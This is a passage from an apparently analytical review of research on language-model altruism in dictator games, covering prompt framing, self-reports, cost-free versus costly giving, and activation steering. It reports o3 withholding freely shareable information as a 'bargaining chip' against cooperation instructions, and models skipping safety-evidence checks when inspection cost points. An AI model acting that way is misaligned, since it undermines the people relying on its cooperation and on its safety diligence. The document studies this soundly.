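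But the disguises changed much more than the label. In the ordinary game, a pot "must be divided" and nobody has a special claim to it, whereas the yen belong to the user. A person can consistently share a windfall equally and refuse to sell their own property at half price. The institutional buyer is an even worse stand-in for a recipient, since few people who care about inequality would want a trader to donate half of a position to a bank. The model's role also changed, from dividing a pot to advising someone about their money, and one of the landlord prompts asked for a prediction of what the landlord would do. Cook and colleagues add that they found the disguises through a lot of trial and error. They were looking for wordings that made models more selfish, so the results are little evidence of how often an arbitrary rewording would have that effect.

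So the disguises are strong evidence against the simplest theory, in which a model puts a fixed weight on the recipient's money and ignores everything else, but much weaker evidence that recognition alone produces the even split. Phi 4 recommended a discount of about half for the yen, although the prompt mentions no game, player or pot. Its rent reductions were small, so it wasn't just picking the midpoint every time.

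Giving the models a biography changed their offers much less than changing the story did. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, with details such as age, job and education. The choice of person explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. The persona seems to have affected the explanations more than the offers. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and justified it in an accountant's language.

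Models still seem able to adopt other preferences. Their choices changed a lot when Fan and colleagues, and Horton and colleagues, told them directly what to care about. A biography leaves the model to guess how generous an accountant from a particular city would be, and giving half may be a reasonable guess for nearly everyone.

### Can you just ask the model?

If choices depend this much on the description, a convenient alternative would be to ask a model how altruistic it is. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on three measures.

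In the first task, models labelled words such as "generous" and "greedy" as self-interested or other-interested, and scored 1 if they always put the positive words with others and the negative words with the self. The average score was 0.87. The task is adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures people's reaction times. Without reaction times, it mostly tests whether a model knows what the words mean, as Andric acknowledges.

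For the second measure, models chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, such as keeping $10 or splitting it evenly with an anonymous person. They picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The options appeared in random order, which matters because order strongly affected answers on the slider. Finally, the models rated their own altruism on 15 statements, averaging 77.5% of the maximum.

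Andric calls the 12-point difference between ratings and choices overconfidence, but the two percentages have no common unit. One is a level of agreement with statements about how the model advises users, and the other depends on which scenarios the researcher included. Easier scenarios would raise the second number and could remove the gap without any change in the models. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one scenario, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help. Waiting counts as the self-focused choice, though it may be the safer advice.

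The correlation between how altruistic models rated themselves and how altruistically they chose was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. That is compatible with no relationship or quite a strong one, and Andric acknowledges that 24 models are too few to tell. Individual self-ratings could be badly misleading. Grok 4 Fast gave itself the second-highest rating but came 21st in the choices, below Llama-3.1-8B, which gave itself the lowest rating and came 18th. A model's self-description may carry some information, but it would be unwise to use it in place of the model's choices.

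The prompts asked what the model would advise a friend to do, so the choices measure its recommendations about other people's sacrifices at least as much as its own willingness to make sacrifices.

Andric's pilot may be the most useful result on even splits. It offered three options, one selfish, one balanced and one altruistic, and every model chose the balanced one every time. The models differed widely only after Andric removed that option. An even split may therefore hide a lot of disagreement about what to do when the safe answer isn't available.

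### People's gifts also depend on the options

This is a serious problem because human giving isn't stable. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave students $5 each and the dictators another $5. Dictators could give away up to $5 in the baseline, and in other treatments they could also take money from the recipient.

| What dictators could do | Gave something | Average transfer |
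|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after earning the money | 6% | −$1.00 |

The standard formulas can't easily explain why the share of givers halved when dictators could also take $1, since people who want to give wouldn't use that option.

In *Dictator game giving*, Bardsley (2008) ran a similar experiment and found that adding the option to take money could reverse people's generosity. He concludes that giving doesn't reveal a concern for others that exists independently of the environment, and that it may be an artefact of experimentation. On this view, a student given money and asked how much to pass on infers that the experimenter expects a gift.

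Other experiments let people avoid the situation. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave dictators two options and let some of them leave it uncertain how their choice would affect the other person. Those dictators were significantly less generous. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind version in which dictators could find out the consequences or stay ignorant of them by clicking a button. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, described in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), some people who gave money as dictators preferred to skip the game when they could collect the full sum without playing, which a person who simply wanted the recipient to have money would not do.

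The other reply is that people have preferences about norms as well as money. List leans towards this view, suggesting that people infer from the available options which norm applies, and that giving nothing becomes respectable when taking is possible. The last row of his table supports this. When both players had worked for their money, two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5. They gave up money to follow a rule, which is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

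In Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026), the option to take reduced the share of givers from 64% to 42%. It also lowered what dictators thought recipients expected, from a gift of about 25 units to a loss of about 17. When recipients had chosen to enter the game, the share of givers fell only from 50% to 43%. Abraham and Krčál suggest that the game with voluntary entry may be a steadier measure of altruism. However, each treatment had fewer than 40 dictators, and the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant.

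Wording alone can also activate a norm. *The power of moral words* (2019) gave people an all-or-nothing dictator choice, varied one verb in the instructions, such as "steal", "take", "give" or "donate", and found that the loaded words changed their choices. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* therefore treats the description of a choice as one of the things people have preferences about.

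### Which reply carries over to models?

The artefact reply seems stronger for models in one respect, because a student has to infer what the experimenter expects from a few cues, whereas a model was probably trained on the published results. The arguments that Phi 4 and Gemma 3 borrowed from the ultimatum game are hard to explain otherwise.

The reply about norms also has some merit. The disguised games changed who owned the money and who would receive it, and a sensible norm should depend on both. Splitting a shared pot in half is conventional, and so is taking 10% or 20% off a rent.

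Some of the results, however, don't look like human norms. Cook and colleagues ran the yen problem with a best friend as the buyer and again with an acquaintance. Most people would presumably offer a best friend a better price, but in all five models the difference was about two percentage points or less, and it didn't consistently favor the friend. No norm explains why Gemini was kinder with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", either.

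The experiments on avoidance may not carry over well to models either. People who prefer not to know seem to want to act selfishly without feeling selfish, and it isn't obvious that a model has a self-image to protect. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, looked for similar avoidance in GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product, for instance in healthcare. A successful launch earned 100 points.

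All four always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and created no obligations. When inspecting cost 60 points, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%. Having to fix whatever they found had a much smaller effect, unless it could also get the launch cancelled.

| Free inspection with... | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 96% | 86% |
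| A duty, and possible cancellation | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% |

So the models mostly avoided evidence because it would lose them points, not to escape the burden of knowing. o3 may be a partial exception, since removing the duty changed its decision in 64% of a selected set of cases. The test wasn't a dictator game, and a model might behave differently if the evidence concerned a particular person it was about to short-change. Still, the results give little reason to expect moral wiggle room in models.

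The norms reply seems to carry over best, but in a weaker form. Many models appear to give the conventional answer for the kind of situation the prompt resembles, and "half" is the conventional answer for a pot of money with two claimants. This disposition can be reliable, but it gives a researcher little basis for predicting what the same model will do with a rent, a discount or a budget.

A cleaner test would keep the ownership, the recipient and the model's role the same and change only how familiar the problem looks. For example, two neighbours might find that their shared water tank has 100 spare litres, and the model, acting for one of them, would decide how much each gets. If the model still gives half, it is less likely to be doing so because it recognises a famous experiment. Repeating List's experiment on a model would be less helpful, because a model that gave less when it could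 take might have a human-like sense of what is decent, or might have learned List's results in training.

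## What giving costs a model: free favours, kept points and other people's money

A gift is evidence of concern for the recipient only if the giver would rather have kept it. A student who gives away $3 in a dictator game goes home with $3 less, but a language model that gives away 30 of its 100 points is not obviously worse off than one that keeps them all.

### What "you keep" could mean for a model

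A typical dictator prompt, from *Sparks of Rationality*, gives the model a sum of money to divide and adds "whatever you don't give, you keep". But nobody pays the model, and it would have nowhere to keep the money. It may answer as a character who could use the money, and the gift then reflects the model's prediction of how such a person would behave. Or it may treat the money as a score to increase.

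Promising a model payment seems to have little effect on how consistent its choices are. When Wang and colleagues removed the payment scheme from their prompts, GPT's consistency index in decisions about risk fell by only 0.004. We can't infer from this whether a promised payment affects generosity.

One way round the problem is to look at what models do and ignore what they want. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article about paying AI systems to cooperate, reports that some researchers don't think it matters whether a model wants a payment, as long as the payment changes its behaviour. By that standard, points are a real payoff if a model acts differently when it can keep them, which is easy to test.

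Another question in the article is whether a payment would go to a single conversation or to the underlying model, meaning every copy at once. This matters here because researchers often have a model play with copies of itself. If the payment goes to the model as a whole, points that move from one copy to another aren't a gift.

### A group label that matters most when giving is free

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) compared allocations with and without a cost. The experiments used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, in societies of eight agents split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between two peers, one from each group, and received a log of what it had given and what others had given it. It then made a series of one-off allocations.

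In the costless version, the agent had to divide all ten points between the two peers, and the prompt stated that the agent itself would receive nothing. In the other version, it could keep as many points as it liked. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the peer from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other peer. The label effect is the extra favouritism an agent with no history shows when it can see the group labels.

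Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the version where they could not keep points. The median effect among those twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep points. The table shows seven of the eighteen models. Its last two columns come from a later test, in which agents could keep points and read a scripted history first.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, can keep points | Favouritism after own group favoured itself | Favouritism after own group favoured the other |
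|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.1 | −7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

The weighted-sum formula explains why a costless allocation is such a weak test. With two recipients it becomes:

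U = x + w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂

If the chooser gets nothing either way, x is fixed, and the best choice is to give all ten points to whichever recipient has the larger weight. An agent with weights of 0.02 and 0.01 would split the points 10/0, exactly like an agent with weights of 2 and 0. So the costless task can show which recipient the agent prefers, but not how much it cares about either. If the agent could keep the points, the one with tiny weights would keep all ten. (The first item of the SVO slider has the same weakness, since the chooser gets 85 points whatever it picks.)

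This makes it hard to interpret other results from tasks where the model gives up nothing. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents divided points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI agent, but not when the prompt described the other group as human. The paper attributes this to a norm about humans that models have learned. That may be right, but the agents lost nothing by dropping the favouritism, so even a very weak reason could have removed it, and the result is little evidence of how much weight the models put on what happens to people.

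Some of the fall in Chen's experiment, however, evidently came from the wording rather than from whether the agents could keep points. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of 10/0 splits from more than half to a quarter, although the agents still couldn't keep any.

Favouritism also fell partly because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model, and an agent that keeps 8 can show at most 2 points of favouritism. In the test that changed the prompt phrase by phrase, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. That is more than 40% of the six points they gave away, compared with roughly 60% for a typical model in the version where agents couldn't keep points. Favouritism therefore seems to have fallen much less as a share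 of what agents gave than it did in points.

### Agents that copy what they have seen

The behaviour the agents had observed strongly affected their allocations, even when they had to give something up to be generous. When the scripted history showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points for every model. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all eighteen models favoured the other group too.

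GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the live games. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more. Seeing only other agents' allocations had nearly the same effect, while seeing only its own had almost none. Chen concludes that Astra's even splits had sustained themselves, because it opened every game with one and then saw an even norm. In a dictator game, then, an even split shows what a model does by default when it has no other information, but not how firmly it holds to that default.

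The history also led nearly all the models to keep far less for themselves, between 0 and 2.8 points after ten rounds. A fixed weight on other people's payoffs can't explain this drop.

The models may still have preferences. Following the local custom about sharing could itself be one, and Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. The history effect also disappeared in some of the weaker models when Chen reworded the prompt, so the strongest version of the claim covers only nine models.

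### Refusing to help when it costs nothing

Helping another agent is weak evidence of concern when it doesn't change the helper's own payoff. Refusing to help in that case could be much stronger evidence that concern is missing, because any positive weight on the other agent's payoff would make helping worthwhile. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a situation like this.

Ten copies of a model worked in a simulated office for twenty rounds. Each agent held different pieces of information and always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. It could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending was free, and the sender kept its copy. The researchers prompted every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted finished about 204 tasks, which the researchers treat as the optimum.

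o3 reached only 17% of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The correlation between performance and general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, was 0.16. Despite the paper's title, that is slightly positive, and with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is striking, but it can't establish a general trend.

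The researchers automated half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one condition, the program made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer, so the researchers attribute any shortfall to withholding. In the other, the program answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a shortfall should reflect incompetence. The table's last column shows how many of the agents' private thoughts contained phrases about withholding, leverage or putting their own tasks first.

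| Model | Normal | Program asks | Program answers | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 0.3% |

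o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the program answered requests and very badly when they had to answer them. The researchers conclude that these three can do the work but choose not to share.

Unwillingness to help probably doesn't explain o3-mini's low output. It fell from 50% to 17% of the optimum when the program took over making requests, and that change shouldn't make a model less willing to help. It does flood the model with messages, because the program asked for every missing piece in every round. o3-mini still answered 76% of requests, but the share of ready tasks it submitted fell from 95% to 61%. GPT-5-mini's output halved even though it answered a larger share of requests than before, 65% instead of 45%. Both models seem to have lost track of their work rather than held back help.

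o3-mini's private thoughts support the same conclusion. It almost never wrote about withholding, even though the runs these thoughts came from averaged only 27 finished tasks. The other condition has a similar problem, since a program answers every request and the agents no longer have to. A high score there doesn't show that a model could have answered requests and done its other work at the same time.

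The evidence that o3 withheld information is stronger. It called one piece of information a "bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled its output. Withholding was probably not its only problem, because the bonus raised the share of requests it answered only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%.

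The withholding by o3 also does not clearly show a lack of concern for the other agents. Its choices may have depended on its beliefs about its partners, since bargaining makes sense if you expect others to hold back unless they get something in return. Sending was free under the rules, but an agent that expected to need leverage would still see it as giving something up. The helpful models' choices are no easier to interpret, because these models may simply have followed the instruction to cooperate.

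The bonus was as fictional as any other points, but it changed o3's behaviour, so it counts as a payoff by the behavioural standard. It could equally have worked as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Explicit instructions to ask, share and submit also raised o3's output, by 83%.

### Dividing someone else's money

An AI agent that can spend real money will usually be spending someone else's. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the principle that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first, and should therefore cooperate with other agents only when both sides benefit. On this view, an agent playing a dictator game for its user should give nothing, because the gift benefits only the recipient.

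Most people don't seem to accept that. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate each possible split of £10 was. Half rated splits made by a human dictator, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than just their own opinion.

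People rated an even split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The gap was largest at £4, where it was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was nearly as large for an even split, so people may partly have objected to a model making the decision at all.

A second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Participants found it more acceptable to reject an offer of $6 or more out of $10 when a model had made it on someone's behalf than when a person had. According to the paper, this suggests a norm that a model should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, because too much generosity is unfair to the person it works for.

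It is not entirely clear whose money participants thought the model was giving away. The instructions for the dictator game stated that the model itself "will receive £10", and the options listed how much the model would get. Some participants may have imagined a machine keeping money that it couldn't use. That would help explain why nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when the dictator was a model. In the ultimatum experiment, the options listed what the person behind the model would receive, and people objected to too much generosity. The games differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people's judgments depend heavily on whose money the model gives away.

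When the money belongs to the user, the model's choice has the same structure as Chen's costless task, because the model divides money between two others and gets nothing either way. An even split means the model either gives a stranger as much weight as its user or guesses that the user would want to share. Calling this altruism would be odd, since the model gives nothing up.

A model that gives away none of its user's money could be selfish on the user's behalf or just loyal. To tell which, a researcher would at least have to state what the user wants and whose money it is.

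### What a real cost might look like

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents had to give up some of their own energy to help others. The agents were five small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They earned energy by answering exam questions and used it up with every token they generated, with larger models using more per token. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some.

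The agents needed energy to keep operating in the simulation, and they never donated any when their goal was to maximise their own. Some did donate when the goal was to maximise the group's energy. Donations made up 29% of Gemma4-E4B's actions under that goal, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened when its goal was selfish.

But they gave only when the prompt set a group goal, much as the agents in *HarvestBench* mostly spared animals only when the prompt included a moral instruction. Hansen and colleagues didn't include a condition with neither goal, which would have revealed more about the models' own preferences. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so donating probably lowered the total the agents were trying to maximise. As in the simulated office, a choice to give something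 up in a complicated setting also tests competence.

Using real money makes these tasks less artificial. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 card to spend however they wished. Seven refused, and the three that spent the money all donated it to charity. The experiment is tiny and rather playful, but it shows why it is hard to tell whether giving is a sacrifice for a model. Donating $5 is a sacrifice only if the donor had another use for the money, and an agent that would otherwise turn it down doesn't seem to have one.

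Some researchers have let models choose how their money is spent. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers promised Claude a budget of at least $2,000 for its interests if it revealed a strong objection to its instructions. In *Making deals with AIs*, models earned shares of a real bounty and said how to spend them. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for tests of its own biases, which the researchers then ran, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a donation to alignment research.

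A model with a budget like this would at least have something to give up. But their developer would presumably approve of the causes these models chose, and a well-trained assistant might name those causes whether or not it cared about them.

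## Changing generosity from inside a model

A gift alone can't show whether a model has an internal process that specifically affects how it treats others or is solving the prompt like any other problem. One way to find out is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its giving changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. If such a process exists, changing it should alter the model's generosity, ideally in other games too, without affecting its answers to unrelated problems.

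### From one word to 2,048 features

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, because it helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder makes the lists easier to read. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a fixed pattern across the 4,096 numbers, and its strength depends on the text. Zhang and colleagues' dictionary had about 262,000 features per layer. One feature makes the model more likely to write "split" or "50", and another makes "zero" more likely.

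To find features connected with giving, the researchers wrote two prompts that were identical except that one described the model as a "generous" decision maker and the other as a "selfish" one. Both asked it to divide $100 with another player and reply only with the whole number of dollars the other player would get. A neutral prompt left out the adjective. The researchers calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens.

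They then subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one, and scored each feature by how far this difference pointed in its direction:

A = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt and d is the feature's pattern. Eight more pairs of prompts varied the stake, the phrasing or the adjectives. The researchers kept the features that scored highly, with the same sign, in all nine pairs. From these they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of all the features in the model's 32 layers.

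Finally, Zhang and colleagues checked which other tasks activated these features. They classed 327 features as heuristic, because these activated more on questions about stereotypes, sentiment and common misconceptions, and 328 as deliberative, because these activated more on arithmetic, logic and multi-step reasoning. They call the groups System 1 and System 2, but stress that this doesn't mean the model thinks in two modes, as people are said to.

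### Swapping activity between the prompts

A feature can differ between the two prompts without affecting how much the model gives. Researchers can test for an effect with activation patching. Suppose a feature has a strength of 6 under the generous prompt and 2 under the selfish one. The researchers run the generous prompt again, force that feature to 2, and see whether the model gives less. They can do this to hundreds of features at once.

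| Prompt | Change to the features | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 46.4% |
| Generous | None | 49.1% |
| Selfish | None | 22.1% |
| Generous | Deliberative features set to their selfish values | 38.8% |
| Generous | Heuristic features set to their selfish values | 48.1% |
| Generous | Random unclassified features set to their selfish values | 48.5% |

Changing the deliberative features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the heuristic features and 0.6 for a random set of the same size from the rest of the 2,048. The 328 deliberative features therefore account for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Swapping feature values from the generous prompt into the selfish one raised giving in a similar way. This is good evidence that the features affect how much the model gives and aren't just correlated with it.

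This result is weaker evidence that generosity comes from deliberation, because the deliberative features are most common in layers 21 to 26 and the heuristic ones in layers 13 to 20. The word "generous" is still in the prompt during patching, so later layers can read it again and undo an earlier change. Features closer to the output may therefore matter more, whatever kind they are. The deliberative group also includes both features that favour keeping money and features that favour equal splits. So the result doesn't contradict Li and Shirado's finding that models give less when they reason, especially as this model had to answer with a number immediately.

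The adjective "generous" raised giving by less than 3 points from the neutral level, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. The contrast used to find the features therefore mostly compares the model's default behavior with its behavior when told to be selfish.

### One vector, several games

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. To change the model's behaviour without one, Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that they add to the activations while the model answers. For each of the 655 classified features, they multiplied the difference in strength between the generous and selfish prompts by the feature's pattern, then summed the results within each layer:

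h′ = h + α·f

where f is the vector and α sets the size and direction of the push. Under the neutral prompt, a positive α moved the gift towards an even split, and a negative α moved it towards nothing.

The researchers then used the same vector in other games. In the trust game, an investor with $100 decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α at 1, and 2.8% with α at −1. Contributions to a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected directions.

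This supports the idea that giving in the dictator game and behaviour in strategic games share an internal component. If the features only encoded the answer to a familiar dictator prompt, we would not expect them to affect how much the model invests.

But a shared component doesn't make the dictator score a good predictor of investment. The unsteered model gave away 46.4% as dictator but sent only 16.4% as investor, even though each dollar sent was worth three to the other player and some of the money might come back. Something other than the shared component evidently kept its investment low. The vector could therefore work as reported even if, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found, elicited preferences fail to predict play.

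The change in investment may not be purely a change in preference, either. A selfish investor sends money if it expects more than a third of the tripled amount to come back, so the vector could have made the model more optimistic about the other player. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that preferences and expectations are partly separate in another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They built one vector for altruism and another for expecting altruism from others, and the second had more effect on the model's predictions of what another player would do. Asking Zhang and colleagues' steered model how much it expected to get back would help show whether the vector had changed its expectations.

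### Altruism, equality or a bigger number?

Zhang and colleagues describe the features as altruistic, but two of their results look more like a preference for equal splits. In the first, positive steering increased giving in a dictator game even though the recipient got only 25 cents for each dollar the dictator gave up. An agent that follows the weighted-sum formula would give nothing here unless it valued the recipient's money more than four times as much as its own.

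The second comes from the ultimatum game, where the model also played the responder and stated the lowest offer it would accept. Positive steering raised that minimum. Simple generosity should presumably lower it, and an agent that puts any positive weight on the proposer's payoff should accept every positive offer, because a refusal takes money from both players. The increase makes sense if the vector represents fairness, since an agent that strongly dislikes being behind will refuse low offers.

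A vector that simply pushed the model towards larger numbers would also produce this pattern, because in all of these games the generous or fair answer is a larger number than the selfish one. All nine pairs of prompts used to find the features also asked for the amount the other player would get.

Zhang and colleagues' names for the features don't rule this out. They label a feature self-interested if the ten words it most strongly promotes include any from a list containing "zero", "0", "low" and "tiny", and fair if they include words such as "half", "equal" or "50". Some of these features could be about quantities and have nothing to do with people. Changing the features associated with emotional words had little effect on giving, which counts against the researchers' tentative suggestion that the model gives to avoid something like guilt.

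A simple check would be to ask the model how much it would keep. If the vector represents fairness or generosity, positive steering should reduce that amount.

### Did steering leave competence alone?

For their own check, Zhang and colleagues ran a placebo test with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. They changed some of the numbers in the questions.

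| Question | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $12, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | $1 | $2 |
| If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 8 days. When did it cover half? | 7 days | 4 days |

Steering barely changed the answers. This is encouraging because many of the vector's features are relatively active during arithmetic and logic, so steering could easily have disrupted these problems. The result is also some evidence against the larger-number explanation, since two of the tempting wrong answers are larger than the correct ones.

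But three questions can't show that the model's competence was unaffected. If the model was already almost certain of its answers, an intervention large enough to change how much it gives might not change them. The questions are also very well known, so the model could answer them correctly from memory even if it had lost some of its ability to work out unfamiliar payoffs.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used a much larger test, checking its steered models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Results can depend on the trait being steered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one steering method largely preserved a model's abilities when it increased compassion, but lowered the MMLU score by 16 points when it increased honesty.

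Even a good exam score wouldn't show that the model understood the game. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, ran 1,000 dictator games on Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to calculate what both players would end up with, which it did correctly in only 571. Ma's version was harder, since both players started with $20 and some dictators could take money as well as give it. Still, a model of the same size and family as the one Zhang and colleagues used often couldn't work out the consequences of its gift, and their study included no comparable question. Asking one with and without steering would test whether steering changes generosity without changing competence more directly than the lily pad problem does.

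A stricter placebo would have the same form as the dictator game but no other person, such as dividing $100 between a safe asset and a risky one. Zhang and colleagues gave the model this task, but as a further test of transfer, because attitudes to risk may be related to social preferences. In their test a changed answer counts as transfer, whereas in a placebo test it would be a sign that the vector isn't specific to other people. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen steered several models along a direction for risk-taking. This clearly changed how patient the models were but made their dictator choices only slightly more selfish, by an amount that varied between models, which is some support for a separate social component.

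### A role or a standing preference?

Even if the vector is specific to how the model treats others, it may not represent what the model prefers when nobody assigns it a character. Zhang and colleagues built it from the words "generous" and "selfish", so adding it might have the same effect as putting one of those words back in the prompt. The model would then be playing a role consistently across games. In that case, the experiment would show how the model carries out an assigned preference, which Fan, Chen and colleagues had already tested without changing the model's internals.

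*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in two larger models that predicts which tasks they will choose. Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones along this direction when the model was acting as its usual assistant, and higher when it played an evil character. Strengthening the direction made the evil character more evil. So a direction can reliably control choices and still represent only what the current character favours.

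The neutral prompt partly answers this objection, because it assigned no character and steering still changed the gift. This shows that the vector can move the model away from its default, but not that the default depends on the same features. A better test would be to set these features to zero under the neutral prompt and check whether the model stops splitting evenly. Researchers could also build a vector without any words for character, by comparing neutral wordings that happen to produce large gifts with ones that produce small gifts. If that vector also affected investment in the trust game, role-playing would be a much less convincing explanation.

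More examples would also help. Zhang and colleagues screened their features on nine pairs of prompts but took the strengths in the vector from only one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used 250 samples for each vector.

### Other ways to steer an allocation

The basic finding, that internal changes can alter giving, also holds in another model and without sparse autoencoders. Sun and Zhang told a model to answer 50 moral dilemmas, about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, either altruistically or selfishly. They used the average difference in activations as an altruism vector. Adding the vector raised the model's average gift as dictator from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. It also made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, which a preference for large numbers couldn't explain. The role objection still applies,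 because the vector came from answers the model was instructed to make altruistic or selfish.

Cook and colleagues also used control vectors to change dictator offers in their Federal Reserve study. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in tasks that included accepting or rejecting ultimatum offers. Steering often worked better than a simple persona prompt, but its advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning.

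The autoencoder's main contribution is therefore an account of which features matter, which should be read with some caution. According to the literature review in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simpler methods can match autoencoders at detecting concepts, and randomised versions can score about as well when other models try to explain their features. Zhang and colleagues' claims about fairness and deliberation depend on the feature names being right, although their patching results don't.

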